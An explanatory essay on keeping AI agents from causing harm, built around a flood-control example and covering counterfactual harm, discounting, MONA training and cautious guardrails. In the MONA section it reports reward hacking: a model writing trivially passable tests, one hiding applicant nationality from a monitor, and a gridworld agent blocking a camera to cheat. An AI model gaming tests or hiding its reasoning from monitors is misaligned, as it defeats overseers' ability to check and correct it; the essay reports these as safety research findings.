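By day 15, the stirred air has changed which futures have a flood, but not how many. The bare ground doubles the number of futures with a flood, and would still double it a thousand days ahead. The agent therefore doesn't need a fixed time limit, because an effect drops out of the comparison once the agent can't predict it, while a lasting effect on the odds stays in.

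This works only if the world model is good. The agent would miss the bare ground if the model left out soil, and the valley's decline if it left out farmers. But if the agent used an AI weather model that suppresses the growth of small errors, its two ensembles could stay apart long after real weather would have mixed them, and the agent would be penalised for effects it can't really predict.

The comparison also takes many simulations. If an outcome has a 10% chance in both ensembles and each contains 50 futures, the two estimates will typically differ by about 6 percentage points through luck, so the agent would often react to noise. To detect that an act raises the chance of a dam failure from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it would need roughly 120,000 futures in each ensemble.

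Comparing outcomes one at a time can miss a change in how often they happen together. Suppose two towns each flood in 10% of futures, usually at different times, and an action makes them flood at the same time. Each town's chance of flooding is still 10%, but the region may no longer have enough rescue boats.

### Who ends up worse off?

Two plans can leave the same number of houses flooded but affect people differently. Suppose 50 of the town's 100 houses will flood if the agent does nothing. One plan saves 10 of them and affects nobody else. Another saves 20 but floods 10 houses that would have stayed dry. Under both plans 40 houses flood, so an agent that compares only totals would rate them equally.

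Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a definition that can. It is roughly the counterfactual account of harm, with a default action in the same circumstances as the point of comparison:

$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})$$

Here $U$ measures how good the outcome is for the person. The agent averages over whatever it doesn't know and gives the result extra weight in its objective. If the default is doing nothing, the first plan harms nobody and the second harms ten households. Richens and his co-authors applied the definition to choosing drug doses, using a model built from randomised trial data. The standard method picked needlessly harmful doses, while theirs found significantly less harmful ones that worked just as well. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a related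 definition to cap how often software leads experts into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

The default action raises the baseline problem again. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default utility, a level of welfare to judge outcomes against. This may suit the reservoir case better, since doing nothing there isn't neutral. The authority could define the default as a dry house and a normal water supply.

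Chaos makes case-by-case comparison harder. Far enough ahead, whether a house floods if the agent acts is almost independent of whether it floods if the agent doesn't. If both chances are 10%, there is a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance that the house floods only if the agent acts, and a 9% chance that it floods only if the agent doesn't. An agent that weights harms more heavily than benefits would therefore be penalised for every house on every distant day, even though it hadn't raised anyone's risk. This is MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument applied to an agent's objective.

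One possible repair is to compare each household's risk with and without the act, instead of single futures. The second plan raises ten households' risk from 0 to 100%, so the agent still counts them. An unpredictable change in a distant storm does not change anyone's risk.

### Cut-offs and discounts

A developer can also limit how far ahead the objective counts anything at all. A hard cut-off ignores everything after a fixed number of steps. Discounting multiplies each later step's reward by a constant factor, so its weight shrinks gradually. With a factor of 0.99, the weights add up to

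$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

The agent therefore has an effective horizon of about 100 steps, although step 100 still has a weight of 0.37. This horizon is about 100 days for an agent that acts daily but about four days for one that acts hourly.

Harms well past the horizon have almost no weight in the agent's objective. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a $1 million loss in 1,000 days counts as $43 today.

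Worse, the agent can gain by pushing harm past the horizon. Suppose it must either release a lake full of storm water today, causing $100,000 of damage, or store the water behind an old embankment that will give way in 40 days and cause $5 million of damage. An agent with a 30-day cut-off doesn't count the collapse, so it stores the water. Ten days later, the collapse falls within the cut-off. If propping up the embankment for another month is cheaper than draining the water safely, the agent will do that, and perhaps do it again the month after.

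The agent may also do nothing about harms it had no part in. For example, if someone else's embankment is due to fail in 40 days, the agent has no reason to spend money on repairs today.

Discounting has a milder version of the same problem. Damage of $200,000 that occurs 100 days from now counts as about $73,000, so the agent would rather let that happen than cause $100,000 of damage now.

Time limits also exclude distant harms that are easy to foresee, such as a buried tank rusting through in thirty years. When foresight is poor, a calibrated forecast has already moved towards the base rate, so discounting the harm as well corrects for the same uncertainty twice.

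If an agent must plan over a limited window, developers can check the state it leaves at the end of that window. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a state as safe if some policy starting from it could avoid failure at all later times. By this test, storing water behind the embankment is acceptable only if there would still be a way to drain it. The test has no time limit, but it depends on the agent's own model of the world. A state can also pass because a way out exists, even if nobody ends up taking it.

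### Short plans and a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a short horizon for a different purpose. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in ways its designers wouldn't want, and particularly hacks that take several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps, but MONA trains each action on only

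$$\text{immediate reward} + \text{overseer's approval}$$

The approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. The agent gains nothing by setting up a future reward unless the overseer thinks the first step is a good idea.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
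- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the wording of its summaries, out of sight of a monitor. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.
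- In a gridworld, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera and pushed in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version of the camera test. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time.

Those results came from using a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with approval learned from data, the best agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned in the loan task when they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the score of the result as approval. Approval has to be based on prediction,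 because an agent can learn to exploit anything that depends on outcomes.

MONA also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited.

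When MONA is used for harm avoidance, the overseer has to predict harm instead of the agent. During training, the overseer can take its time and commission research. But if the overseer can't foresee that the farmers will leave, the agent can still empty the valley through a long series of steps that the overseer approves.

### Blocking acts that look too dangerous

Developers can also leave the agent's objective unchanged and add a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an act if its estimated chance of harm is too high. But the estimate may be wrong.

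Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose relying on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. Suppose the agent has three theories about the old embankment, each with a weight based on the evidence so far:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| It is sound | 90% | 1% |
| It has a weak section | 9% | 30% |
| It stands on sand | 1% | 90% |

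The weighted average is 4.5%, so a guardrail that applied a 5% limit to the average would allow the act. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by weight and drops any whose share of the running total is below a minimum, here 5%. It keeps the weak-section theory, whose share is 9/99, or about 9%, and drops the sand theory, whose share is 1%. It then uses the worst remaining estimate, 30%, and blocks the act.

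The researchers prove that if the minimum share is below $\delta$ times the weight the agent gave the true theory before seeing any data, that theory will stay on the list with probability at least $1 - \delta$. As long as it stays, the guardrail won't underestimate the risk. But the guarantee can require extreme caution. To be 95% sure of keeping a true theory that started with a weight of 1%, the minimum share must be below 0.05%. The sand theory would then stay on the list, and the guardrail would use 90%.

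In a test, a simulated agent made up to 25 choices among ten options, any of which could "explode". The most cautious settings prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every option, so the agent earned very little. Moderate settings did about as well as using the average. With a 10% risk limit, even a guardrail given the true odds allowed many explosions, because taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to at least one explosion 93% of the time.

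The proof also assumes that the list of theories includes the true one. That assumption is reasonable for theories about an embankment, but nobody has a list of theories about the valley's farmers that is certain to include the true one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address another danger, that the forecaster shades its estimates to steer events. They would train it only to explain a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after its forecasts. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system acts, $p_1$, with the chance if it abstains, $p_0$, and blocks the act if this difference in log-odds is too large:

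$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Clearing the wood raised the long-run chance of a flood from 10% to 20%, an increase of 0.81 in log-odds. An act that raised the chance from 1 in a million to 2 in a million would increase the log-odds by 0.69. A limit of 0.5 would therefore block both acts, even though the second adds very little risk.

Small permitted risks can add up here too, so the 2026 proposal sets a separate limit for everything the system does over its deployment. If each daily release added 0.01 and the increases simply accumulated, a year of releases would raise a 1-in-10,000 risk to about 1 in 260. The proposal suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases but leaves the details to future work.

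The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous forecaster. The limit depends on how rare such forecasters are among those that fit the data equally well, and on how much training favours them. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, which are the main problem with forecasting the valley's future. And it assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, so an agent that can flood a town by doing nothing would need a safer default.

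*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that software can block every forbidden output of a language model and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. The water authority can write an exact check for releases above a fixed rate, but nobody can write one for releases that will hurt someone in twenty years.
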